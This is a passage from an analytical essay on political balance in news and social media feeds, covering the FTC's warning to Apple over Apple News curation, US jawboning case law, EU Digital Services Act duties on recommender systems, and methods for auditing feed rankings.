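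The ratings are open to question too. The MRC applied AllSides's outlet ratings to every story, whatever its subject. According to Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026), the MRC's "leftist" outlets included the Associated Press, a news agency whose reports appear in newspapers of all kinds. The Associated Press wrote that article, so it was reporting on a study that criticised it. The MRC's headline figures also lack a baseline for how many of the stories available to Apple's editors came from right-leaning outlets. If few did, a low share would be less surprising, though zero would still be hard to explain.

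These criticisms undermine the claim that Apple cut its customers off from conservative news, but they barely weaken the narrower finding that Apple's editors hardly ever gave right-leaning outlets a morning slot. That would be a platform-wide tilt rather than a filter bubble, because editors, not personalisation algorithms, chose the stories. Such editorial choices are also the kind that *Tornillo* protects most clearly.

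### The FTC chairman's letter to Apple

On 11 February 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. According to FKKS, Ferguson cited two sources, the MRC and a New York Post article. The Post was among the outlets whose absence the MRC had complained about. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that President Trump had reshared a Post report on the study before the letter was sent.

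Ferguson conceded that he couldn't order balance. "The FTC is not the speech police," he wrote, and it had no authority to make Apple curate the news to suit any ideology. He relied on the FTC Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. The FTC's announcement quotes him on three ways political favouritism in a news app or feed might break that law. The table shows what the agency would have to prove for each and the main difficulty it would face.

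| Ferguson's theory | What the FTC would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service | Apple promised to select news in one way and did it in another | The promise must be specific enough for Apple to have broken it |
| Failure to disclose | Reasonable customers expect no political favouritism, and knowing about it would affect their choices | Many readers already assume that news editors have a slant |
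| Unfair injury | The selection causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | Readers can pick their outlets or open another app |

Apple could answer the first two theories without promoting more conservative stories, by telling readers that its editors choose outlets by their own judgement and that the result may lean to one side. This disclosure would also make the supposed injury easier for customers to avoid. The FTC's own 1980 policy on unfairness further weakens the injury theory because it ordinarily excludes emotional and other subjective harm, and missing a conservative column doesn't harm a reader's finances or health.

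Ferguson argued that the First Amendment does not protect companies that mislead their customers. That is plainly right for a false claim about a phone's battery, which a laboratory can test. But to judge a claim that a news service is neutral, the FTC would first have to define neutral news, perhaps as equal thirds from left, center and right or as a mix that matches the electorate. Punishing Apple for not meeting that definition would come very close to the government-defined balance that Kagan rejected in *Moody*.

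Courts have also been reluctant to treat broad statements about openness as factual promises. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a false-advertising claim against YouTube by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, because YouTube's statements that it was committed to free speech were opinion. The case involved a different statute, so it doesn't bind the FTC directly, but it suggests that Ferguson would need a much more definite promise than a general impression of neutrality.

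An investigation can burden speech even if the agency never sues. Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* page, which is fiercely critical of him, describes court rulings against the FTC in disputes with Media Matters, a liberal press monitor, and with the World Professional Association for Transgender Health. In the second dispute, in May 2026, Judge James Boasberg found that the agency's demand for internal documents had probably chilled the association's speech, because staff feared that the FTC would distort their private discussions. A month later the FTC sued the association in a different court. Apple had received only a warning letter, in February, so these rulings would help it mainly if the FTC went on to demand documents.

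Blackburn increased the pressure eight days after Ferguson's letter, endorsing his concerns and giving Apple until 4 March to answer five questions. She asked how Apple divided the work between editors and algorithms, how its featured stories were spread across the political spectrum, and whether it had audited the app for bias. An outside auditor would want much of the same information, but a senator who requests it while warning a company about its politics can influence which stories it features merely by asking.

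### The renewed demand and the Newsmax deal

On 30 November 2026 the MRC's president, David Bozell, wrote to Ferguson asking him to investigate Apple further. Bozell argued that the tilt had continued under Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, and cited the 12-month count. That count covers months both before and after Ferguson's warning, so the total can't show how much the selection changed in response.

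On the same day, Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers whose reporting would feed into Siri AI, the new version of its voice assistant. *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning* (Shalev, 2026) reports that there were 25 publishers, including the Associated Press, CNN, The Guardian and Newsmax, a right-wing American cable channel. *Apple Signs AP, BBC, CNN and More to Feed Real News* (Faisal, 2026) also lists The Telegraph, a conservative British newspaper, and reports that Apple expects to add more.

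*Apple's Rotten Source* (Darcy, 2026) reports that the choice of Newsmax angered executives at other news organisations. Newsmax agreed to pay about $107 million in total to settle lawsuits by two voting-machine companies over its coverage of the 2020 election, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, scored it 20 out of 100. Apple said a broad set of up-to-date sources would make Siri's answers more timely and accurate. Newsmax's chief executive, Christopher Ruddy, stressed a diversity of "credible news sources and perspectives". Adding a source to widen the range of views can make the whole less accurate, and any company with a target for political balance faces the same problem.

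Crosby and Sims mentioned the deal alongside Ferguson's letter and wrote that Apple had faced pressure to promote right-wing media. Shalev put the two events together in a headline. The only public evidence connecting them is the order in which they happened. Apple already had a commercial reason to sign up publishers. In August, MacRumors (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Apple was offering them multiyear deals, with a nine-figure budget, that would pay them when Siri used their work. This explains why Apple wanted partners but not why it chose Newsmax. The record is consistent with a wish to serve conservative customers, a low price or fear of the FTC. The two companies have disclosed no terms. An internal message discussing Newsmax in light of the FTC's complaint would be far better evidence of Apple's motive than the timing.

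The deal also doesn't address the MRC's complaint, which was about the morning selection in a different app. The partner list doesn't show how often Siri will use Newsmax. If Siri draws nearly all its political answers from the Associated Press, the range of available sources will have grown, but exposure diversity will have hardly changed.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or carries. It can violate the First Amendment even if no official issues an order. In the leading early case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors withdrew the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission had set up an unconstitutional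 system of informal censorship.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court applied that rule to Maria Vullo, who supervised insurance and banking in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that after a school shooting she had pressed companies to stop doing business with it, and had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. They said officials may criticise a view and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use their power to punish or suppress it. Courts should ask whether people could reasonably understand an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse action. Relevant factors include the official's tone and power over the recipient, how the recipient took the message, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

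*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, concerned pressure on platforms themselves. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users claimed that Biden administration officials had pushed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. A federal judge in Louisiana broadly restricted contacts between officials and platforms, and an appeals court cut back most of the order, as Techdirt's *murthy v. missouri* page recounts. The Supreme Court then threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not trace particular moderation decisions to particular officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. The justices therefore never decided whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

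The 2026 case against the former attorney general, Pam Bondi, had the link between government pressure and a platform's decision that was missing in *Murthy*. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group of nearly 100,000 members for reporting sightings of immigration agents around Chicago. Facebook's moderators had removed only five posts and comments from it, and had told her that these did not count against the group. Then the activist Laura Loomer complained about the group to Bondi and to Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that Facebook disabled the group two days later, and that Bondi announced the removal the same day as the result of "outreach" from her department.

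Rosado's fellow plaintiff was the company behind Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of immigration raids. Apple had dropped the app from its App Store. In April Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He regarded public statements by Bondi and Noem about prosecutions as "thinly veiled threats". Calvert (2026), in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, contrasts their conduct with Trump's vigorous condemnation of jawboning at the start of his second term.

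The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois then issued an injunction, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It forbids the officials to take any "formal or informal" action to pressure Facebook or Apple over the group or the app, and it required the government to notify both companies. On 12 November the government agreed to make the order permanent, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, a statement from FIRE, the free-speech organisation that represented the plaintiffs.

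*The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge could stop the threats but could not make Facebook or Apple restore anything, because the companies have First Amendment rights of their own. *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026), from Focal News, reports that Eyes Up is still available on its website and in Google's app store, and that the maker of ICEBlock, another banned app, has a similar lawsuit under way.

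### Did the Apple letter cross the line?

Ferguson's letter is harder to judge than Bondi's conduct. He runs an agency that can investigate and sue Apple, he mentioned possible violations of the law, and he urged Apple to take "corrective action swiftly" if its curation didn't match its terms. Under *Vullo*, all of that counts towards a threat. But he tied his request to Apple's own terms and disclaimed any power to impose an ideology. Regulators also have to be able to warn companies about real violations, and a letter is a mild way to do it.

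Much therefore depends on whether his real concern was consumer protection or getting more conservative stories promoted. The FTC had earlier warned Alphabet, Google's parent company, over claims that Gmail's spam filter caught Republican fundraising emails but not Democratic ones, so both warnings took up conservative complaints. One test of the agency's good faith would be whether it applied the same reasoning to a platform that favored conservative content. Researchers measured a conservative tilt on X in 2023 and a Republican one on TikTok in 2024, and either platform would be a suitable test case if its terms or public statements promised neutrality.

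A court may never decide the question. Apple could challenge the letter, but it deals with the FTC on many other matters and might prefer a quiet adjustment to a public fight. An outlet that lost its morning slot would have to prove that the letter was the cause, and Apple could offer an editorial or commercial reason for any change, as the platforms could in *Murthy*. Rosado was able to sue because Facebook disabled a particular group on a particular day. A gradual shift in the mix of featured stories would not involve a deleted page or an obvious victim. Pressure to rebalance may therefore be harder to challenge in court than pressure to remove, even though both can change what millions of people read.

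### The FTC's censorship inquiry and YouTube

The Apple letter was part of a wider campaign. In 2025, in one of his first acts as chairman, Ferguson asked social media users to tell the FTC if platforms had punished them for their speech or political affiliation, such as by cutting off their income or secretly limiting their reach. MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) traces the agency's interest in YouTube to that inquiry into "censorship".

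*Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by late August 2026 the FTC was in the final stage of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube, according to people familiar with the investigation. Investigators were examining whether YouTube had broken its own rules when it banned or downranked content. People might have joined believing they could post certain material, only for YouTube to remove it or suspend their accounts. It wasn't clear which accounts were involved, and the investigation could still end without action. A settlement would need the votes of Ferguson and Mark Meador, the commission's two Republican members. YouTube declined to comment. No lawsuit appears to have followed by early December.

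In a talk in Aspen in August, Ferguson had argued that consumer protection law applies to a company selling access to online speech just as it does to one selling widgets, and that a company has to follow whatever rules it sets. By that argument, the YouTube case looks stronger than the Apple one. YouTube publishes detailed rules, and people whose channels it closes can lose their audience and income. The FTC could check whether YouTube followed its rules without defining political balance. But platforms usually reserve wide discretion in their terms, and applying a rule against "harmful misinformation" requires a lot of judgement. If the FTC had to second-guess those judgements, it would again face the problem raised by *Moody*.

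Ferguson's theory could also discourage companies from being open about rebalancing. If a platform promised that like-minded content would never exceed half of the political posts in anyone's feed, the FTC could check that number, and the platform might break its promise overnight if raters moved one large newspaper from centre to left. A platform that promised only "relevant" posts would face much less legal risk. Critics of secret ranking changes want companies to publish their targets, but if a regulator treats every published target as a promise, companies' lawyers have a reason to keep the targets vague. The FTC could reduce this effect by pursuing only deliberate or substantial departures from a stated policy.

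### Missouri's rule on choosing a moderator

According to Techdirt's *moody v. netchoice* page, Missouri attorney general Andrew Bailey announced a rule in May 2025 that would require social media companies to let users choose outside content moderators instead of relying on the platform's own. Bailey called it the first of its kind in the country and said it was based on *Moody*. Techdirt's Mike Masnick replied that *Moody* weighs against such a rule, because the Court treated moderation as the platform's own expression.

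Both positions have some merit. Under such a rule the state would not set the mix of left and right, and liberal and conservative users could pick different moderators. That avoids the aim that Kagan condemned, and Bailey could point to her remark that governments may use competition law to protect access to many sources. But the rule would make a company display an arrangement of posts it had not chosen, which resembles the reply that Florida tried to make the Miami Herald print. A court might accept the rule for a feed that only reflects users' behaviour, a case that *Moody* left open, and reject it for a feed that applies the company's own standards.

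A court seems unlikely to answer that soon, because there is no sign that the rule ever took effect. Missouri now has a different attorney general, Catherine Hanaway. In October 2026 she asked TikTok how it promotes content to children and young adults, not who gets to moderate that content, according to KBIA's *Missouri AG demands TikTok explain how content reaches young users* (2026).

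## What do laws outside the United States require?

The main laws on social media feeds in the European Union, Germany, Canada and Australia do not require platforms to show a set mix of political views. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest, because it requires the largest platforms to examine how their ranking affects public debate and to reduce any harm. The measures in force or under discussion regulate what companies disclose, what process they follow, what choices they give users, and how prominently they show particular content.

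European governments could have gone further than American ones. *Moody* ruled out ideological balance as a reason for a US state to interfere with a company's feed, but European human rights law gives states a duty to protect diversity. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) explain that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of diversity. They must refrain from censorship and also make sure that the media can offer, and the public can receive, a range of perspectives. Governments have usually done this with subsidies, limits on media ownership and public broadcasters, and some also police balance on television. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted Moldova's decision to revoke a channel's licence over repeatedly one-sided news.

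### Disclosure: publishing the criteria and keeping to them

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers all but the smallest online platforms. Platforms must set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems, the Act's term for feed ranking and similar tools (Council of the EU, 2022). They must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. A platform with several rankings must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, notes that a platform need not disclose every parameter.

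These criteria do not reveal the political mix they produce. X could truthfully disclose that it favours posts likely to draw replies without users learning that this brings them posts from opponents who infuriate them. But Article 27 would make secret rebalancing difficult. A rule that replaced a quarter of someone's political posts would almost certainly be a main parameter, so a company that left it out of its terms would probably break the law.

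Germany goes further and holds companies to the ranking criteria they publish. Its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, covers "media intermediaries", such as search engines and social networks, with more than a million monthly users in the country. They must publish their central ranking criteria and how they weight them. Section 94 bars intermediaries with great influence over how easily people find journalism from discriminating against journalistic outlets. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if its criteria unfairly and systematically hinder particular outlets.

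Suppose a network says it ranks news by recency and predicted reading time. A nationalist weekly would have a strong complaint if the network secretly halved its reach, but probably none if the weekly did badly because few people finished its articles. The case would be harder to judge if the network openly demoted content that matches users' views. The rule would apply to every outlet, but a paper whose readers all share its politics would lose more reach than one with a mixed readership, and it could argue that the rule unfairly hinders it.

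The German ban protects publishers, so a reader whose feed has narrowed can't use it, and the media authority normally acts only when an affected outlet complains. The treaty's reach is also uncertain. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an Austrian law, that one member state cannot impose general obligations of this kind on platforms established in another, and many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

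### Process: assessing risks and reducing them

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the companies that run these services must identify the "systemic risks" arising from them. These include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression and media pluralism. The companies must consider how their recommender systems influence each risk and account for differences between countries.

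Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one option. The Act's recitals, which explain the articles without adding duties, suggest that companies may need to correct the criteria behind their recommendations or improve the visibility of "authoritative information sources". They also call for special consideration of freedom of expression.

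A platform might find that its ranking shows users in one country 20 percent more posts from right-wing parties than a chronological feed would. It would first have to decide whether this harms elections. The Act sets no baseline or threshold, and the company might argue that the posts are simply popular. If it accepts that there is a risk, it could give predicted replies less weight, demote threats or make the chronological feed easier to find. It could also require equal shares of left-wing and right-wing posts, but it would struggle to justify that as proportionate because it would be reducing the reach of lawful posts based on their politics.

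An independent auditor checks the company's compliance each year and gives a positive or negative opinion. The company must publish its risk assessment, its measures and the audit, though it may remove confidential material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission can also publish guidelines on particular risks. Its 2024 guidelines on elections recommended that recommender systems give users meaningful choices and control over their feeds, with due regard for media diversity and pluralism. This is about as close as the Commission has come to describing a good mix of content, and it includes no numbers.

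Under the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, a media company can declare to a very large platform that it is editorially independent and accountable to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation. Before the platform suspends such a company or reduces its visibility for breaking the platform's rules, it must give its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. This procedure doesn't cover ordinary changes to ranking weights, even if a newspaper loses half its readers as a result. It also doesn't apply when a platform acts to meet its DSA duties on systemic risk, so a platform could demote an outlet to protect an election without warning it first.

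### The cases against X and TikTok

The Commission has been investigating X's recommender system since it opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023, and it added three technical measures in January 2025, as EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* reports. It asked X for internal documents about the system, ordered it to keep documents about future changes, and sought access to some of its technical interfaces.

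In January 2026 the Commission widened the case again to cover whether X properly assessed and reduced all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including the risks of switching to one based on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (CGTN, *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems*, 2026). The same day, the Commission announced a separate investigation into Grok's features on X, mainly over sexualised images of real people (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

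The Commission does not appear to have announced any finding on X's recommender system by early December 2026. Its Grok investigation was also still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA, but this was for breaching transparency rules, as Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) explains. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act in July 2026. Such a plan normally follows a finding of breach, so it presumably concerns the transparency rules too, rather than the recommender system.

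The Commission has moved faster against TikTok. In February 2026 it provisionally found that features such as infinite scroll broke the DSA by encouraging compulsive use. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine could be about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

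A second provisional finding, on 6 November, concerns something closer to a filter bubble. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one kind of video the more someone interacts with it. The Commission objected to both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

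The harm in this case is to mental health, from long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission could try to apply the same reasoning to political videos, because the Act lists civic discourse as a risk alongside well-being. But it would need evidence that a narrow political feed damages public debate, and experiments on attitudes have so far found small or mixed effects. The remedy would also be more contentious, because TikTok would have to decide which other political views to show someone who is getting a run of nationalist videos, whereas it can interrupt a run of sad videos with almost anything.

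### Choice: feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms do not have to make this version the default. Very large search engines have the same duty, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law.

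A chronological feed of followed accounts meets the requirement, as would a list of the most popular posts in the country. Both would remove the personalised selection that defines a filter bubble, but wouldn't guarantee a wide range of views. The chronological feed still depends on whom the user follows. A popularity list shows everyone the same posts, so it can't isolate users from one another, but the list could lean one way, much as YouTube's recommendations to bots in France leaned to the extremes.

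European privacy law also limits how platforms can rebalance personalised feeds. It treats political opinions as specially protected personal data, which a company generally may not process unless the user explicitly consents or another narrow exception applies. Demoting like-minded content requires an estimate of each user's political leaning, so a platform would probably need consent first. Demoting threats or adding the same news to everyone's feed requires no such estimate. EU law therefore makes the methods with better evidence for reducing hostility easier to carry out than a party quota.

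Australia's "My Feed, My Way" proposal would require platforms to offer users over 16 a simpler choice between personalised recommendations and posts only from accounts they follow, according to *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* (Jungco, 2026). Platforms would have to tell both new and existing users about the option or face penalties of up to AU$109.2 million (about US$79 million). Notifying existing users matters because many people never open the settings. The proposal is more specific than Article 38, since a list of popular posts wouldn't satisfy it. But users would still follow the accounts the algorithm had already led them to, which on X was enough to preserve much of the algorithm's effect.

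French campaigners want users to have more than two options. In September 2024 more than 60 civil society organisations and academics signed a call in Le Monde for "algorithmic pluralism". They proposed a market in middleware, independent software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. A user might pick a ranking built by a newspaper, a company or a community. Missouri's proposed rule on outside moderators is based on a similar idea.

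Reviglio (2025), in *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms*, argues that the French campaigners chose the wrong name, because having many algorithms to choose from is plurality, while pluralism concerns the range of views that people actually encounter. If every nationalist picked a nationalist ranking and every socialist a socialist one, people might encounter a narrower range of views despite having more algorithms. Reviglio would therefore set minimum standards for tools that let users explore other viewpoints. These standards would help only people who want variety, unless the law also made the tools compulsory.

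### Prominence: promoting chosen content

Canada's Online Streaming Act (2023) lets the broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, require streaming services to make Canadian programmes easier to find, including original programmes in French. Canadian radio stations have had quotas for domestic music since the 1970s, so the principle is familiar.

The law has two limits that matter for political feeds. The regulator may not require a service to use a specific algorithm, so each company decides how to make Canadian programmes more visible. The law also excludes most of what people upload to social media. It is aimed mainly at services such as Netflix and Spotify, and a Canadian comedy helps these companies comply just as a documentary about Parliament does.

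Nationality is also easier to measure than political slant. A regulator can check where a programme's producer and performers come from, and the answer does not change with critics' opinions. If a law required prominence for "right-leaning" or "left-leaning" programmes, officials or the raters they appointed would have to label them, and those labels would be disputed just as slant scores are.

Reviglio suggests that European rules might give prominence to public service media or professional journalism, just as older rules made cable companies carry public broadcasters. He also mentions balanced exposure to political issues during elections. Prominence for public broadcasters would be easy to enforce, but it could favour the government in countries where ministers control them.

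### Why none of these laws sets the mix

Each approach settles little about balance for the example user from earlier, whose 100 political posts include 60 from the left, 25 from the centre and 15 from the right.

| What the state controls | Main measures | Effect on the 60/25/15 feed | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | DSA Article 27, German treaty | None directly, but users can read the main criteria | The criteria and their weights |
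| Process | DSA Articles 34 and 35, European Media Freedom Act | Depends on which risks the company finds | What counts as a tilt and how to correct it |
| User choice | DSA Article 38, Australian plan, French proposal | Depends on the feed the user picks | The default, and how attractive the alternatives are |
| Prominence | Canadian streaming law | Little, because the promoted content need not be political | How to promote it |

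The DSA's legislators had reasons to avoid a quota for political views. The Act covers 27 countries with different party systems, and a mix that reflected Swedish politics would make little sense in Hungary. Any single mix would also have favoured one theory of democracy over the others. Finally, a quota would enlarge or shrink authors' audiences because of their politics, and freedom of expression protects both authors and readers.

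The Act does give companies a reason to consider diversity, since media pluralism is among the rights they must protect. Reviglio calls it unclear how the rules would, or even should, put that into practice. One platform could therefore rebalance its feed and cite Article 35 as justification, while another could leave its feed alone and argue that there is no proven risk, and both might pass their audits.

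### Accountability or guesswork?

Critics of such open-ended duties worry that companies will try to guess what officials want. The Commission, which is led by politicians, decides whether a company has done enough about "civic discourse". A platform facing a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover might quietly demote a party that those politicians dislike, without being asked. It might also cut political content altogether, because politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook and losing some of it would probably cost far less than the maximum fine. American regulators came to believe that the fairness doctrine had a similar effect on broadcasters.

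Companies sometimes choose to withdraw. After Canada passed a separate law in 2023 that required large platforms to pay news publishers, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. Although that duty was specific, the case shows that a platform may respond to a law meant to support journalism by showing people less of it.

Supporters reply that companies already exercise this power and that the DSA only makes them explain how. The Act has safeguards that Andrew Ferguson's letter to Apple lacked. Companies choose their own measures, even when the Commission invokes special powers in a crisis, and must weigh the effect of those measures on free expression. They must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. Outside auditors review their compliance, vetted researchers can apply for data, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. A party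 that suspected a platform of demoting it could at least start from some published material.

The record so far better supports a different criticism, that companies can satisfy the process without examining the risk. Vergnolle found that X never assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports, even though it had built Grok into the platform. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle cites an estimate that X's users later generated and spread at least 23,000 such images with Grok. If a company can leave out a feature that produces plainly illegal images, it can as easily leave out a political tilt, whose harm is much more debatable.

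X is a poor test of whether guesswork leads companies to over-comply, though, because its owner openly quarrels with regulators. A more cautious company might comply too eagerly. Over-compliance would also be hard to see, because a demoted politician's posts stay online and a company can describe the change as a general improvement in quality. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

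Vergnolle writes that the American administration is pressing European regulators to scale back their enforcement of the DSA. A company could respond by weighing what officials in Washington and Brussels want, and the content of the law would matter less than which officials seemed more likely to act.

The Commission could make its requirements clearer by asking platforms for measurements instead of a particular mix of political views. Guidelines could require each very large platform to report, for every country, how its ranking changes each party's share of posts compared with a chronological feed. Platforms could publish the results without first agreeing that a tilt was harmful. The Commission would still have to decide how large a tilt justified action, and whether to act on one that favoured the parties in power.

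## Who could check the company's choice, or make it instead?

Neither American nor European law sets the political mix of a feed, so the company decides. It could publish its plans, let outsiders audit the results, let users choose, or accept an outside body's decision. Companies and regulators have tried some version of each, though rarely to rebalance the political views users see.

A hypothetical case makes them easier to compare. Eight weeks before a national election, a platform plans to halve the ranking score of any post that its classifier flags as hostile to political opponents. Of every 100 political posts users see, 40 lean left, 20 are centrist and 40 lean right. The classifier flags 12 percent of the left-leaning posts, 18 percent of the right-leaning ones and none of the others. If halving a post's score also halves its views, left-leaning posts lose 6 percent of their views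 and right-leaning posts lose 9 percent. Non-political posts fill the gaps, so the right-leaning share of the political posts users see falls from 40 to 38.7 percent, while the left-leaning share stays at 40.

A rule that demotes hostile posts doesn't mention any party and has better experimental support than a quota. But right-wing politicians would still want to know why they had lost more of their audience just before a vote.

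### Publishing the plan

Outsiders could judge the change only if they knew its aim, how the company measures slant, what mix it wants, what its tests found and how each political side fares. The company's published entry might look like this:

| What to publish | Entry for this change |
|---|---|
| Aim | Show people fewer posts that insult or threaten their political opponents |
| Slant method | Ratings of outlets and frequent posters, which the company uses only to measure side effects |
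| Target mix | No quota, but the company will stop if either side's share of political views moves by more than two points |
| Test results | Four weeks on 100,000 users, with figures for hostility, time spent, complaints and opt-outs |
| Effect on each side | The left loses 6 percent of its views and the right 9 percent |

Most of the argument would be about the last row. Right-leaning authors may have written more hostile posts, or the classifier may have misread their posts more often. The company could find out by having reviewers from both parties recheck the flagged posts. Suppose they found that the classifier was wrong about 10 percent of the flagged left-leaning posts and 25 percent of the flagged right-leaning ones. The correct flags would then be 10.8 per 100 posts on the left and 13.5 on the right, a gap of 2.7 instead of 6. More than half of the original gap would be classifier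 error, which the company could fix before launch. People could still argue about the rest as a consequence of the rule.

Companies publish much less than this. X's published weights show how much a reply counts, but not which party gains from it. Facebook made 63 emergency "break glass" changes to its feed around the 2020 American election, and the public has descriptions of only 12. Those descriptions come from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the Capitol attack, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). Jackson helped write the memo. Some of the changes cut a post's distribution by a percentage equal to the classifier's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 70 percent likely to break the rules would lose 70 percent of its distribution.

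Scientists often register an experiment before running it, so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that platforms don't register significant changes to their algorithms. A public register could hold a dated version of the table above for every change likely to affect political posts. Kevin Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that platforms change too fast for academics to repeat each other's studies, so the law should make companies measure and disclose their own effects.

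The weakness of disclosure is that the company assesses its own work. Its staff choose the tests, the raters and the wording, and they have a reason to be vague if a regulator treats every published limit as a binding promise. A detailed account of the classifier would also help authors evade it, though the company could publish error rates without the classifier itself.

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe this year's mandatory filings as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand, and they built an AI search tool to get through them. The topics they found running through the filings of 12 services were the protection of minors, age checks, generative AI and scams, but not political exposure. The filings also include outside audits, and auditors sometimes contradict the company. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's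 reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub still hasn't introduced the checks.

### Three ways to audit a feed

Outsiders who want their own measurements can use automated accounts, browser extensions or the platform's data.

Automated accounts need little hardware. Figeac and colleagues used three machines to run 180 sessions a day with bots that browsed YouTube's French news section. In the imagined case, auditors would need about 23,000 political posts from before the change and another 23,000 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 1.3 points. That would take 82 accounts, each seeing 20 political posts a day for two weeks before the change and two weeks after. Auditors would actually need more posts than this, because posts in the same feed resemble each other.

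The harder problem is that the news also changes during those four weeks. If a right-wing candidate had a bad fortnight, the right's share of posts might fall even if the ranking hadn't changed. The company could solve this by keeping a random 1 percent of users, called a holdout, on the old ranking until after the election and letting auditors compare them with everyone else. Outsiders can't create a holdout themselves.

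Platforms rarely cooperate with experiments, and even when they do, later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings. Tucker and Allen's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* presents browser extensions as one possible answer to both problems. Extensions record what real people see and, as in Piccardi's experiment, can also reorder it. But they cover only volunteers on desktop computers, and a platform can obstruct them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political ads volunteers saw, saying it broke the company's rules on data collection.

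Platform data could cover every user, but an auditor who relies on them learns only what the company recorded and chose to hand over. Park's audit of a news app, for example, used internal logs that recorded which articles the system recommended to each user each day, but not whether those articles ever appeared on the screen.

| | Automated accounts | Browser extensions | Platform data |
|---|---|---|---|
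| What auditors see | What the system shows to scripted behaviour | What volunteers see on a desktop computer | Potentially everyone's feed |
| Company's cooperation | Not needed | Not needed, but it can obstruct | Needed |
| Can auditors test another ranking? | No | Yes, on the volunteer's own screen | Only if the company agrees |
| Main blind spot | Real people's habits | Phones, and people who don't volunteer | Anything the company doesn't record or mention |

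### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election studies

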